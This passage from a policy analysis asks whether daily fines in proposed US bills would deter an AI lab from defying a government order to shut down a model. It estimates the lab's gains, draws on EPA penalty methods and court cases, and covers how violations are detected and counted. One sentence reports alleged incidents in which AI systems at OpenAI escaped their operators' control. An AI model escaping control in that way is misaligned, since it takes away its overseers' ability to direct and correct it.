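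In the low case, the lab gains $5.75 million, which is less than either maximum fine, so deterrence depends on how much of the fine the lab expects to pay. The $10 million fine deters only if the expected penalty is more than 58 percent of its face value. For the $20 million fine, 29 percent is enough. In the middle case, neither fine would deter the lab even if it were certain to pay in full the same day. In the high case, the larger fine is about a ninth of the gain.

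The fines would have more effect on a lab of OpenAI's size. At $109 million a day, the same assumptions give gains of about $3 million in the low case and $16 million in the middle case, so a fine of $20 million a day would outweigh both if payment were prompt and certain. In the high case, the gain would still be more than five times the fine.

### Computing power the lab has already paid for

The margin could approach 100 percent mainly because labs reserve computing power years ahead. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counted $630 billion of deals in the October filing and found that Anthropic could not cancel 70 percent of them by value, so it must pay for that capacity whether or not it uses it.

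Anthropic's total commitments for computing and infrastructure have since grown to about $895.4 billion, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Of that, $69.8 billion falls due by the end of September 2027, or $191 million a day, slightly more than Anthropic's daily revenue in the third quarter. A week after that report, the company raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

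The lab must pay for the computing it has committed to buy whether it obeys or defies the order, so this bill should not be subtracted from the gain. A regulator who deducted it from revenue would conclude that the lab had nothing to gain from staying open, when closing would lose it sales and save it almost nothing. The commitments also put pressure on executives, since a lab that expects to pay $191 million a day for computing will be reluctant to go even a few weeks without sales.

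If an order covered only customer access, the lab could train new models on the idle chips, so the gain from defiance would be less than $184 million. An order that also halted training and internal use would remove that option.

### Customers who do not come back

The three cases count only the sales that a lab loses that day. A customer who switches to a rival during a shutdown may stay there, so the loss would continue after the order ends. According to Kahn, many of Anthropic's contracts let customers reduce their usage or terminate with little or no notice. In June the company had about $10.8 billion in remaining performance obligations, which is contracted revenue it has yet to earn. That would be about 59 days of sales at the third-quarter pace.

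Even a small lasting loss of business greatly raises the estimate. In the middle case, obeying costs the lab in the worked example $46 million a day in sales. If each day offline also drives away 1 percent of that business for a year, the lab loses another $460,000 a day for 365 days. That is $168 million in sales, worth $101 million at a 60 percent margin. The gain from one day of defiance then rises from $28 million to about $128 million. If only 0.1 percent of the business left for a year, the lasting loss would still add $10 million, as much as the FRONTIER Act's entire fine.

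Nobody knows how fast a lab would lose customers during a shutdown, and the rate would probably change as the shutdown went on. Few companies would replace a supplier after one day, but many might after three weeks, once they had tested an alternative. The third week of defiance would then be worth more to the lab than the first, while a flat daily fine would stay the same. Later the gain might fall, because defying the order would do little to win back customers who had already settled with another supplier.

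The loss would be especially large for a fast-growing lab. Rijo reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900 percent in September, meaning existing customers were paying roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. When such a customer leaves, the lab loses any future increase in that customer's spending as well as the current amount. Growth this fast won't last, so it would be wrong to project it forward for years, but it helps explain why a lab might be desperate to avoid even a short interruption.

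### Using the model for research

A lab's own staff use its models to write code and run experiments. An order that covers internal use would slow this work, and none of that loss appears in revenue.

One way to gauge the scale is by what the lab spends on research computing. Kahn gives $9.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives $8.945 billion for all computing and infrastructure, so Kahn's number probably includes other research costs, such as salaries. Subtracting the $2.4 billion cost of revenue from the smaller total leaves about $6.5 billion, or $36 million a day, for research and other uses. If losing the model made that spending a fifth less productive, the lab would waste about $7 million a day, which is more than the whole gain in the low case.

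The real loss could be larger, because computing is only part of the research budget and models are becoming more valuable to researchers. In early November Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". On November 10 it said in an amended filing that it had met the definition, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A lab in that position would see a shutdown as a delay to every later model, and might fear that a competitor would overtake it in the meantime.

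A lab could comply with an order to cut off customers and still benefit from using the model in its own research. If the order also covered internal use, G would be higher, and so would the fine needed to enforce it. Breaches would also be harder to detect, because customers would notice if the model were still on sale but not if only the lab's engineers were using it.

### What defiance would cost in lost business

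Defying a government order would itself drive some customers away, and G should be reduced by whatever the lab loses as a result. Businesses that can switch quickly when a model goes offline could also do so if it became illegal. The largest customers have the most to lose from a legal dispute, and about 250 of Anthropic's customers each brought in more than $10 million over the past year. A FRONTIER Act order could bind customers as well as the developer, so businesses that kept using the model and cloud companies that resold it might worry about their own liability.

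If the customers lost through defiance are as profitable as the ones the lab is trying to keep, the lab breaks even when defiance loses it as much revenue as obeying would. In the low case, obeying costs the lab in the worked example 25 percent of 25 percent of its revenue, or 6.25 percent. If defiance would drive away more than 6.25 percent of its sales, obeying would be more profitable even without a fine. In the middle case, the break-even loss is 25 percent. In the high case, obeying would cost the lab all its revenue, so without a fine, defiance would be more profitable as long as any customers stayed.

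An administration that had ordered a shutdown could also stop buying from a lab that ignored the order, and might bar its contractors from using the lab's products. If these customers supplied 2 percent of revenue for the lab in the worked example, losing them would reduce its sales by $3.7 million a day.

Investors could lose far more than the fines would cost. Anthropic's offer price in November valued it at about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). A 1 percent fall would erase $15 billion, as much as 750 days of fines at $20 million a day. Movements of that size are routine. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the price fell about 17 percent during the first day of trading, from $114.99 to around $95 by mid-afternoon.

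But defiance might not hurt the share price more than obedience would. The order itself would be bad news either way, and shareholders might prefer a lab that kept selling its best model and paid the fine. Only the difference between the effects of defiance and obedience belongs in G. Adding a fall in the share price to the loss of customers would also be double counting, since investors mark the shares down largely because they expect those customers to leave.

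Shareholders who wanted Anthropic to obey would have little power to make it do so. The company's founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects, so its directors can legally obey an order at the shareholders' expense. Investors still have influence because Anthropic has $900.9 billion of commitments and may well need to raise more money, and because its employees hold shares.

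Those employees might also leave. Lorica reports that Anthropic's annual revenue per employee has passed $6.6 million, so 100 resignations would correspond to $1.8 million a day in revenue. Sales would not drop immediately, though, and losing a few key engineers might do more damage than the average suggests. Some employees might instead resent a lab that obeyed an order they thought was foolish. Employee reactions could therefore raise or lower G, but resignations over open defiance of a safety order seem more likely.

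Finally, the model might cause the harm the government feared. Victims would sue, and the lab would have a weak defense because it had ignored an order to switch the model off. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, notes that the company already warns investors of liabilities its insurance may not cover. If the lab had to pay for all of a $1 billion disaster, a daily risk of 0.1 percent would cost it an average of $1 million a day, and a risk of 1 percent would cost it $10 million, more than the gain in the low case. However, the lab will act on its own estimate of the risk, which may be much lower than the government's.

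Suppose defiance costs the lab in the worked example 5 percent of its sales because private customers leave, another 2 percent in lost government business, and $1 million a day in expected liability. In the low case these losses come to about $7.4 million a day, so the lab should obey without any fine. In the middle case they come to $8.7 million and reduce the gain to about $19 million. A fine of $20 million a day would then be just enough, if the lab expected to pay all of it at once. In the high case the losses still leave a gain of about $170 million. Commercial pressure can therefore remove much of the incentive to defy a narrow order, but very little of the incentive to defy one that threatens the whole business.

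### Whether $1 million a day is enough

The Senate bill that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would set a minimum fine of $1 million a day. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* described the sum as "high enough to bite even the sector's largest companies" and said it would probably deter companies from treating penalties as a cost of doing business.

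The claim was doubtful even then. In the third quarter of 2025, a daily fine of $1 million would have been 6.7 percent of Anthropic's daily revenue. In the low case, the company would have gained about $470,000 from each day of defiance, so the fine would have worked if Anthropic was more likely than not to pay it promptly. In the middle case, it would have gained about $2.3 million a day, more than twice the fine.

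A year later, $1 million was 0.5 percent of Anthropic's daily revenue. The fine is about a sixth of the gain in the low case and less than a twentieth of the gain in the middle case. Two days' revenue would cover a full year of fines at that rate, $365 million. A court could impose more than the minimum, but a lab deciding whether to comply could not be sure it would. The fine might still affect a much smaller developer whose model passed the bill's computing-power threshold but earned little.

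### The fines compared with the lab's cash

Anthropic had $146.6 billion of liquidity, or money it can draw on quickly, on September 30, according to Nolan. This includes cash, short-term investments and an unused credit line. It would cover fines of $20 million a day for about 20 years, $10 million a day for about 40 years, or $1 million a day for about 400 years.

These figures leave out the company's other expenses, and lenders might withdraw credit from a lab that defied the government. Yet even if Anthropic set aside the $69.8 billion it owes for computing by September 2027, it would have $76.8 billion left, enough for more than ten years at $20 million a day. The November share sale then raised $81.3 billion, though some of that may have gone to existing shareholders who sold stock.

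A lab with this much money could pay the fines for as long as an order would realistically last, so it is far from judgment-proof. For the same reason, the fines would not force it to stop for lack of cash.

The fines might strain OpenAI's finances sooner because it spends more than it earns. At $20 million a day, defying the order for a quarter would cost $1.84 billion and increase its $10.9 billion adjusted operating loss by 17 percent. OpenAI would have to pay that from its reserves or with money from investors, who might object to funding defiance of a federal order.

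Anthropic's liquidity also means it could afford to obey. If it shut down every model for 135 days, the length of one provisional order and one final order under the FRONTIER Act, it would lose about $24.9 billion in revenue, or 17 percent of its liquidity. But the maximum fine for a single continuing violation over the same period would be $1.35 billion, so financially, obeying would cost about 18 times as much as paying the fine.

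## How the US Environmental Protection Agency calculates and recovers the gain from a violation

To fine a lab more than it gained by defying a shutdown order, a regulator would have to calculate the gain and defend the figure before a judge. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has been doing this with polluters since 1978. Its usual method assumes that a violator saved money by postponing or skipping some expense, and that the violator's sales would have been the same if it had obeyed. Neither assumption fits a shutdown order, because a lab would spend little to obey one but would lose sales. A lab's case would need EPA's second, less developed method, which is for companies that profit from sales they should never have made.

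### The 1984 penalty policy

EPA still bases its penalty policies on *A Framework for Statute-Specific Approaches to Penalty Assessments* (1984). Staff who follow it add the economic benefit, which is what the violator made or saved by breaking the rule, to a gravity component, which is an extra amount for the seriousness of the violation. A company that only had to hand back its gain would lose nothing by breaking the rule. The gravity component leaves it worse off than competitors that obeyed.

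Staff base the gravity component mainly on the harm the violation did or could have done and on how much the regulatory scheme depends on the rule. They may increase it for a large company that would otherwise hardly notice the penalty. They then adjust it for factors such as willfulness, cooperation and past violations. They can raise or lower it by up to 20 percent for willfulness on their own authority, but need unusual circumstances to go further. These adjustments normally do not change the economic benefit component, so even a cooperative first offender still gives up everything it gained.

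Later policies adapted the formula to particular laws. EPA's *RCRA Civil Penalty Policy* (2003), which covers hazardous waste under the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA), adds a "multi-day" amount for violations that continue. A long violation can therefore raise the penalty in two ways, by increasing the violator's gain and by adding a punishment for continuing.

The total is a target for settlement talks, and staff usually keep it confidential. The target rises if the violation continues during long talks. EPA allows staff to settle for less than the economic benefit only if the benefit is below about $10,000, a court would be very unlikely to award it, or a compelling public interest requires a lower settlement. One such interest is ending an imminent danger to health when no court order is available. Staff must record their reasons for settling for less.

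A lab that defied a shutdown order could come close to fitting that last exception. An official might well give up most of the fine to get a dangerous model switched off the same day, and a lab that expected this would be less deterred by the fine.

### How the BEN model works

Since 1984 EPA staff have used a computer program named BEN, short for "benefit", to calculate most of the economic benefits of violations. It counts savings from delayed costs and avoided costs. A factory that builds a treatment plant three years late still pays for the plant, but it can invest the money elsewhere in the meantime, so the plant is a delayed cost. The wages, power and chemicals that the plant would have used in those three years are avoided costs, because the factory never pays for them.

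EPA explained the calculation in a Federal Register (2005) notice. EPA's BEN model compares what the company actually spent with what it would have spent by complying on time. It adjusts both amounts for inflation and tax, and converts them to their value on the day the violation began. The difference is the initial gain. BEN then increases that gain up to the day the company pays the penalty, using the company's cost of capital, which is the average return it has to pay its lenders and shareholders.

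Suppose a factory should have opened a $10 million treatment plant in year 0, but opened it in year 3 and paid its penalty in year 5. As in one of EPA's own examples, prices rise by 1.8 percent a year, the tax rate is 40 percent and the cost of capital is 10 percent. Suppose also that tax deductions for the plant's depreciation are worth 30 percent of its price.

Building on time would have cost $7 million after tax. By year 3 the price had risen to $10.55 million, or $7.38 million after tax. But the factory could earn 10 percent a year on its money in the meantime, so it would have had to set aside only $5.55 million in year 0. The delay was therefore worth $1.45 million. The factory also avoided the $500,000 a year it would have cost to run the plant, which saved it $300,000 a year after tax. Three years of those savings were worth $0.75 million in year 0, ignoring inflation.

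| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cost of building on time, after tax | $7.00 million |
| Cost of building three years late, after tax, valued in year 0 | $5.55 million |
| Gain from the delay | $1.45 million |
| Gain from three years of avoided running costs | $0.75 million |
| Total gain in year 0 | $2.20 million |
| Total gain with five years' return at 10 percent | $3.54 million |

The 1984 policy also has a rule of thumb, which adds 5 percent of the delayed capital cost for each year of delay to the avoided costs after tax. For this factory, the rule gives $1.5 million plus $0.9 million, or $2.4 million. That is $1.1 million less than the full calculation, because the rule leaves out the return on the savings up to the payment date.

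Companies have fought hardest over that last step. Some commenters told EPA that it should increase past gains only at the rate on safe government bonds, as some experts do when they calculate compensation for accident victims. EPA replied that a penalty, unlike compensation, is meant to take away what the violator gained. In its example, a company gains $519,767 by installing $10 million of equipment one year late. If EPA increases that gain at the company's own 10 percent cost of capital, the company owes $571,744 a year later and breaks even. At a safe rate of 2.6 percent, it would owe $533,281, which is worth only $484,801 to the company a year earlier, so it would keep about $35,000 of the gain.

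BEN therefore removes the advantage of paying late, which neither House bill does, but it does not account for the chance of escaping the penalty altogether. If the factory had a 50 percent chance of paying, the gravity component would have to equal the economic benefit for the factory to break even. The policy does not ensure this, because staff set the gravity component by the seriousness of the violation and not by the odds of collecting.

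### Profits that exist only because of the violation

Some violators profit from an illegal act without saving on compliance costs. A dealer who sells the banned pesticide DDT, for example, could not have made the sale legal by spending more. EPA used to call such gains "illegal competitive advantage" and now usually calls them wrongful profits. Smith-Watts (2021), an EPA official, explains in the training presentation *Economic Benefit & Using the BEN Model in RCRA Cases* that wrongful profits come from doing something the law forbids, while delayed or avoided costs come from failing to do something it requires.

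BEN cannot calculate wrongful profits because it counts only costs, on the assumption that revenue would have been the same with or without the violation. Staff must calculate these profits separately, as the extra revenue minus the cost of earning it. The 1984 policy suggests estimating the number of illegal transactions and multiplying by the average profit on each.

EPA considered building a second computer model for these cases but dropped the idea. Most commenters thought no single program could cover such varied situations, and the agency agreed in its August 2005 notice. It also decided not to issue formal guidance at that time, so staff would continue to work out each case on its facts.

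Twelve days later the agency received a critical review of a white paper it had drafted on the subject in 2003. The white paper sorted cases into four groups: companies that gained market share, sold banned products, started operating before they had a permit, or ran above their permitted capacity. In the review, *An Advisory of the Illegal Competitive Advantage (ICA) Economic Benefit (EB) Advisory Panel* (2005), EPA's Science Advisory Board found both the term "illegal competitive advantage" and the four groups unhelpful. Market share benefits a company only if it brings in profit. The board proposed asking only how much each violation had increased the company's profits.

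It also warned against adding extra profits to avoided costs without checking for overlap. Suppose a factory makes 1,000 units while ignoring a rule that would have cost it $10 a unit. If it had obeyed, it would have made only 800 units, because each of the other 200 earned too little to cover the extra $10. Those 200 brought in an average profit of $5 each. The factory's gain is therefore $8,000 in avoided costs on the 800 units plus $1,000 in profits on the other 200, or $9,000. A penalty that added the $1,000 to $10,000 in avoided costs on all 1,000 units would count part of the gain twice.

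The board's broader complaint was that EPA did not explicitly account for the chance that a violator would be caught and punished. It recommended that the agency estimate that chance, at least roughly, and raise penalties to offset the chance of escaping punishment. It also urged EPA to consider basing penalties on the harm done, but accepted that the violator's gain is the right basis if the law aims to stop an activity completely, as a shutdown order does.

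The agency has since standardized the calculation for at least one kind of case. Its penalty policy for vehicles and engines (EPA, 2021) includes a method for approximating the benefit from selling devices that defeat emission controls. So a regulator can write a formula for wrongful profits if the illegal product varies little from case to case.

### What courts have accepted

EPA uses BEN mainly for settlements. At trial, the government relies on a financial expert, whom the other side can cross-examine. The estimate only has to be a "reasonable approximation", as Smith-Watts puts it, but someone must be able to explain every step. In a 2020 case against VSS International, EPA gave an administrative judge a page of BEN results showing a benefit of $28,159. The judge wrote that the page was not enough because nobody had explained the full calculation, but she accepted the figure based on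 other evidence in the record.

Federal judges have often set penalties by multiplying the violator's economic benefit. In 1997 a court in Virginia found that the pork producer Smithfield Foods had gained $4.2 million by delaying proper treatment of its slaughterhouse waste, and fined it three times that amount, $12.6 million. The appeals court upheld most of that decision. A Pennsylvania court put the steelmaker Allegheny Ludlum's gain at about $4.1 million and doubled it to $8.2 million. In 2004 an appeals court sent that penalty back for recalculation, partly because the trial judge had refused to consider whether laboratory errors had overstated the company's discharges.

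These multiples partly compensate for the chance that a violator never has to pay, an adjustment the Science Advisory Board wanted EPA to make openly. If the benefit already includes a return up to the payment date, a penalty of twice the benefit deters a company that puts its chance of having to pay above one half, and a penalty of three times the benefit deters one that puts it above one third.

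The closest precedent for a lab is a case against Dean Dairy in Pennsylvania. The dairy sent more waste to Union Township's sewage plant than its permit allowed. The court reasoned that the dairy could have obeyed by producing less, so it measured the dairy's benefit by the profit it would have given up. That profit was $417,000 a year, or about $2 million in total, and the judge doubled it to set a $4 million penalty. The dairy objected to the use of profits, but the appeals court upheld the penalty in 1998. A lab under a shutdown order is in much the same position, since it can obey only by selling less.

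A judge who skips the calculation can have the penalty overturned, as happened in a case against the refiner CITGO. In 2006 its refinery at Lake Charles, Louisiana, spilled about 54,000 barrels of waste oil after heavy rain. The trial judge fined the company $6 million without deciding how much it had saved by having too little storage. In 2013 an appeals court threw out the penalty because the Clean Water Act required him to consider this economic benefit and he had not estimated it. The trial court then raised the penalty to $81 million.

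### What the two methods would find at a lab

If Homeland Security ran BEN on a lab that had defied a shutdown order, the program would calculate the lab's gain from what it had failed to spend. That would be very little, perhaps the staff time needed to notify users and preserve records. In the middle case for the worked lab, defiance keeps $46 million a day in sales, but the lab spends $18.4 million a day serving those customers, which it would have saved by obeying. A calculation that counted only costs would therefore show that defiance had made the lab worse off. Smith-Watts tells EPA staff to treat a negative result as a benefit of zero.

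According to a footnote to EPA's Federal Register notice, if a company could have complied only by stopping all production, its gain counts as illegal competitive advantage and BEN does not apply. A lab ordered to stop serving an AI model is in the same position with respect to that model.

The wrongful-profits method subtracts the $18.4 million from the $46 million, which gives the full gain of about $28 million a day, or $1.24 billion over the 45 days of a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act. An official who used only BEN would report a benefit of zero for that period.

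Part of this calculation would be easier to do for a lab than for a polluter. Labs that charge by usage have to record what each customer used, so their billing records would show how much use of the model they sold during the violation and at what price. The Kill Switch Act would let Homeland Security subpoena those records.

The hard part is estimating what the lab would have earned if it had obeyed. The Science Advisory Board noted that an investigator can observe only what happened and has to infer what would have happened otherwise. The middle case assumes that customers would have moved half of their spending to the lab's older models. If they had moved three-quarters, the gain would be about $14 million a day, and if they had moved only a quarter, it would be about $41 million. A lab that never obeyed the order would have no record of which share was right, so its expert would argue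 for the highest and the government's expert for the lowest.

An order to shut down every model would remove most of this uncertainty, because the lab would have had nothing else to sell if it had complied. The board's advice on banned products would apply directly and the benefit would be the profit on all the sales, so the method would be most reliable where the gain is largest.

An estimate of the lab's gain would be least reliable for customers the lab kept after the order ended. The EPA Science Advisory Board discussed a company that starts operating six months before it has a permit and needs a year to reach full sales. The head start affects the company's sales even after the permit arrives, but the board cautioned that an estimate becomes more speculative the longer the effect is supposed to last. Similarly, a lab that defied an order would keep some customers for a year or more who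 would otherwise have left, but a judge might well refuse to count that gain.

The benefit to the lab's own research would be harder still to recover, because it may not bring in money until long after the hearing. The board debated whether to base a penalty on the gain a violator expected when it broke the law or the gain it actually made. Most members could imagine cases where the expected gain was the better measure, but they couldn't agree on a general rule. For research, a regulator would have little choice but to use the expected gain. The best evidence would be any plans and forecasts the lab had written down.

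An official estimate would therefore probably be lower than the lab's real gain. It would tend to include sales made during the violation, which are easy to prove, but leave out later sales and faster research, which are harder to prove.

### Whether the law tells officials to count the gain

The Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act require whoever sets a penalty to consider the violator's economic benefit. The Kill Switch Act, as Lieu introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives, has a similar list of factors but omits economic benefit. Homeland Security would have to consider the nature and gravity of the violation, the company's culpability, its previous violations, its good-faith efforts, whether it had disclosed the violation voluntarily, and any other factor "that justice may require".

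The emergency section of the FRONTIER Act, as Obernolte introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives, does not list what a judge should weigh in setting the fine. If the Attorney General sued to collect the fine, the judge would presumably choose the amount.

| Law | Is economic benefit a listed factor? | Other guidance on the amount |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act | Yes | Includes size of business, compliance history, good faith, duration and seriousness |
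| Clean Water Act | Yes | Includes seriousness, history of violations, good faith and effect on the violator |
| RCRA (hazardous waste) | No | EPA adds economic benefit under its own policy |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No | Five named factors and a catch-all |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | No | None |

Homeland Security could still recover economic benefit by publishing a penalty policy under the catch-all. Smith-Watts points out that RCRA, the hazardous-waste law, doesn't mention economic benefit either, and that EPA relies on its own policies to recover it. But a lab could argue that Congress left economic benefit out here on purpose, because it had included it in other laws. The department could also change its policy at any time, and a lab that expected a friendlier administration might count on that.

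Adding economic benefit to the penalty factors in the bills would make the most difference for a narrow order. In the low case, the lab in the worked example gains $5.75 million from each day of defiance. Under the Kill Switch Act as it stands, the department could fine a cooperative first offender $2 million a day, and none of the listed factors would direct it to consider the $3.75 million a day that the lab kept. If economic benefit were listed, the department would have to estimate the gain and explain any fine below it. If it skipped the estimate, a court could throw out the penalty, as happened in the CITGO case. Recovering the full gain would take $5.75 million of the $20 million daily maximum, leaving up to $14.25 million a day for gravity.

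The economic benefit factor could occasionally help the lab. If defiance drove away enough customers, as it might in the low case, the benefit would be zero, and the lab would cite that as a reason for leniency. The department could answer that the other factors justified a large fine anyway. Under EPA's policy, a violator already owes a separate amount for the gravity of the violation, even if it gained nothing.

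In the middle case, the factor would have much less effect, because the gain exceeds the maximum daily fine in both bills. An official finding of that gain might persuade the department or a judge to charge the maximum, but they could not add a gravity component to it.

EPA's method has worked in court partly because the legal limits on penalties were far above the violators' gains. Smithfield had so many violations that its maximum penalty was more than $170 million, about 40 times its economic benefit, so the judge could set a penalty of three times the benefit without approaching the limit.

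## From violation to payment: detection, day counts, hearings and delay

A lab deciding whether to defy a shutdown order will care more about its chance of paying the fine than about the amount set in the statute. The government has to detect the violation, prove how many days it lasted, win a ruling that survives appeal, and then collect the money. Each step lowers p, the chance of payment in the deterrence test, or delays payment.

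### Finding out that a model is still running

Customers would soon notice if a suspended model were still on sale, especially under the Kill Switch Act, which requires the lab to tell them about the order. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act imposes no such duty, and Commerce must publish final orders but need not publish provisional ones. Customers might therefore use a suspended model for up to 45 days without knowing it was suspended, although Commerce could detect the violation by opening an account.

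Use inside the company is much harder to detect. An inspector could learn little from power consumption, because the lab can run permitted models on the same chips. The inspector would need the lab's logs of which weights it loaded onto which machines, and would have to check that a file labeled as an older model was one. If California's allegations are right, OpenAI publicly disclosed only about a third of the losses of control it acknowledged to investigators, though none of those incidents violated a shutdown order. A lab would try harder to hide a violation, but its employees might also be more willing to report one.

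Narrow orders are harder to police than broad ones. Under the FRONTIER Act, as Obernolte introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives, Commerce could limit a model's suspension to certain users or purposes, or to cases where specified safeguards are missing. An inspector who found the model running would have to work out whether that use was allowed. The order would also cover later models trained "in substantial part" on the suspended model's outputs, but the bill sets no percentage. Commerce would have to obtain the training data and then argue about whether, say, a tenth of it coming from the suspended model was substantial.

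Under the Kill Switch Act, once a lab confirms that it has carried out an order, Homeland Security must verify this through an audit, the model's operating data, an on-site inspection or other forensic review. Failing to confirm is itself a breach with the same $20 million maximum. But the bill sets no deadline for this check. It also doesn't require a second one, so a lab could pass and quietly restart the model a week later. To catch that, the department would have to use its general power to investigate and issue subpoenas.

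The FRONTIER Act's emergency section does not provide for audits. Elsewhere, the bill lets Commerce require a very large developer to get an extra assessment from a licensed outside evaluator, for example to monitor changes in risk after a serious incident. This power applies to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, so it would probably cover the lab in the worked example. But refusing the assessment would cost at most $1 million a day, compared with $10 million for defying the order, so a lab that was secretly running a model would rather refuse. The refusal would at least make Commerce suspicious. These assessments could not begin until Commerce had written its licensing rules, which are due 180 days after enactment.

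Water regulators have an easier job because polluters must report on themselves. In *Chesapeake Bay Foundation Inc v. Gwaltney of Smithfield Ltd* (1986), the case against a Virginia meatpacker rested on violations recorded in the company's own monitoring reports. A company that stops reporting can end up worse off. In a case that the Environmental Law Reporter (1987) summarized, the court held that a polluter could not prove compliance because it had failed to file its quarterly reports, and found it in violation for the entire three-year period.

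Neither House bill shifts the burden of proof in this way. The Kill Switch Act comes closest, because it would make failing to preserve operating records a separate breach of the emergency section. If Congress also let courts presume that a model was running whenever its logs were missing, hiding internal use would become much riskier for a lab.

### When the count starts and stops

An order under the FRONTIER Act takes effect when Commerce serves it on the developer, but it must include a timeline for compliance. If the order allowed 72 hours for a safe shutdown, a lab that did nothing would probably start to owe fines on the fourth day. The Kill Switch Act requires the lab to preserve records and notify users "as soon as practicable", but it doesn't set a deadline for the shutdown itself or require the order to include one, so a lab could dispute the first few days. Three disputed days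 would be worth up to $60 million in fines.

The day count under the FRONTIER Act ends when the lab obeys, the order lapses or Commerce rescinds it. A provisional order can lapse before its 45 days are up, because it expires seven days after Commerce decides on the lab's request for a hearing. If the lab requests a hearing on the day it receives the order and Commerce takes the full 30 days to decide, the order expires on day 37 unless a final order has replaced it. An early request could therefore reduce the maximum fine from $450 million to about $370 million.

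Obeying late stops the day count but does not erase the days already counted. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Atlantic States Legal Found. v. Tyson Foods, Inc* (1990) summarizes an appeals court's ruling that a polluter that complies after being sued can still owe the penalties the suit demanded, even if the court no longer needs to order it to stop.

### How one day can count more than once

Courts applying the Clean Water Act have counted violations on days when nobody measured one. The company Gwaltney had exceeded daily limits on some pollutants and monthly average limits on others. The trial judge counted each breach of a monthly limit as a violation on every day of that month, and the appeals court agreed. The Supreme Court later overturned the decision on a different point, but other courts continued to use the counting rule, including the Eleventh Circuit in *Atlantic States Legal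 Foundation, Inc. v. Tyson Foods, Inc.* (1990).

The rule for counting days can greatly change the number of violations. In Atlantic States Legal Foundation's case against Universal Tool, both sides agreed that the company had exceeded daily limits 413 times and monthly average limits 53 times. The plaintiff wanted to count each monthly violation as 30, which would raise the total from 466 to about 2,000.

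Judges have also counted several violations on the same day. In *U.S. v. Smithfield*, the pork producer's case, the court counted each permit limit broken on one date as a separate day of violation, which helps explain why the maximum penalty exceeded $170 million. Another appeals court counted a single discharge as a violation of two limits, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1990).

Suppose a lab defied an order under the Kill Switch Act, told none of its users and deleted its logs. If a court followed *Smithfield*, it might count three breaches a day, for a maximum fine of $60 million a day. That is more than twice the $28 million a day that the lab in the worked example gains in the middle case. But a lab could easily avoid two of the three breaches by emailing its users and keeping its logs, so counting breaches separately would mostly raise fines for careless labs.

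The FRONTIER Act could multiply the fine by the number of companies involved, because its penalty applies to any "person bound" by the order. Suppose a lab defies an order through a subsidiary that runs its servers, while a cloud company that knows about the order keeps reselling the model. The Attorney General could seek up to $10 million a day from each of the three, or $30 million a day in total. The lab would argue that it and its subsidiary made one decision and so committed one violation. The cloud company would probably comply first, since it keeps only part of each sale but faces the same maximum fine. Under the Kill Switch Act, by contrast, an order binds only the covered company, and affiliates count only toward the revenue threshold.

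To use this rule, the government would have to know who the affiliates are. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, points out that the bill would create a federal registry of large developers and make them disclose their owners.

Courts are more likely to count many days of violation when the count sets only a maximum penalty. The Environmental Law Reporter (1987) describes a case under a part of the Clean Air Act that made a $10,000 daily penalty mandatory. Because the penalty was mandatory, the court declined to follow the water cases and would not treat a broken quarterly average as a violation on every day of the quarter. Both House bills set maximum penalties, so the water cases fit them well. The Senate bill sets a mandatory minimum of $1 million a day, so courts might count fewer days under it.

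### Stretching the 30-day cure clause

The Kill Switch Act exempts violations caused by technical defects if they are corrected within 30 days, and the violations do not have to be trivial to qualify. On a literal reading, a defect that kept an entire model running would be exempt, and a new defect the following month would start another 30 days. The bill also does not specify who has to discover the defect. If only the lab's discovery counts, the lab could delay the start of the 30 days by not looking for defects.

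The clause would still not cover open defiance, because a decision to ignore an order is not a defect. Courts have also been strict about similar excuses. The Clean Water Act gives some relief for violations caused by a single operational upset, but in the 1990 case on double counting, the company lost that defense because no violent storm, bursting tank or other exceptional event had caused its discharges. A judge would probably want similar evidence of a real fault from a lab, and would hesitate to interpret an emergency power in a way that suspended it for a month.

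The clause could do real damage when a lab only partly complies. In the low case, a lab that left a fifth of the service running and blamed faulty software would gain about $1.15 million a day, or $35 million over 30 days, and might owe nothing. Homeland Security would have to prove that the fault was deliberate, probably from internal messages. Congress could close this gap by exempting emergency orders from the clause.

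### The right to a jury

Even if Homeland Security proves a violation at its own hearing, it may be unable to make the lab pay. The Seventh Amendment to the U.S. Constitution preserves the right to a jury in "Suits at common law", which broadly means cases that English law courts used to hear. In *Tull v. United States* (1987), which involved a developer accused of filling wetlands, the Supreme Court applied this right to government suits for civil penalties. The jury decides whether the defendant broke the law, and the judge sets the penalty. In *Work v. Tyson Foods, Inc.* (1989), an Arkansas jury found that Tyson had violated the Clean Water Act, and the judge fined the company $1,000 a day, a tenth of the maximum.

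The government had sued Tull in court, whereas the Supreme Court's *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) concerned a case that an agency had decided itself. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had accused the fund manager George Jarkesy and his firm of fraud, tried them before its own administrative judge and fined them $300,000. The Court ruled that they had a right to a jury, mainly because civil penalties are meant to punish, and punishment was traditionally a remedy of the law courts, but also because the accusation closely resembled fraud at common law. The Court left an exception for "public rights", a loosely defined group of matters such as immigration and tax collection that Congress can assign to agencies.

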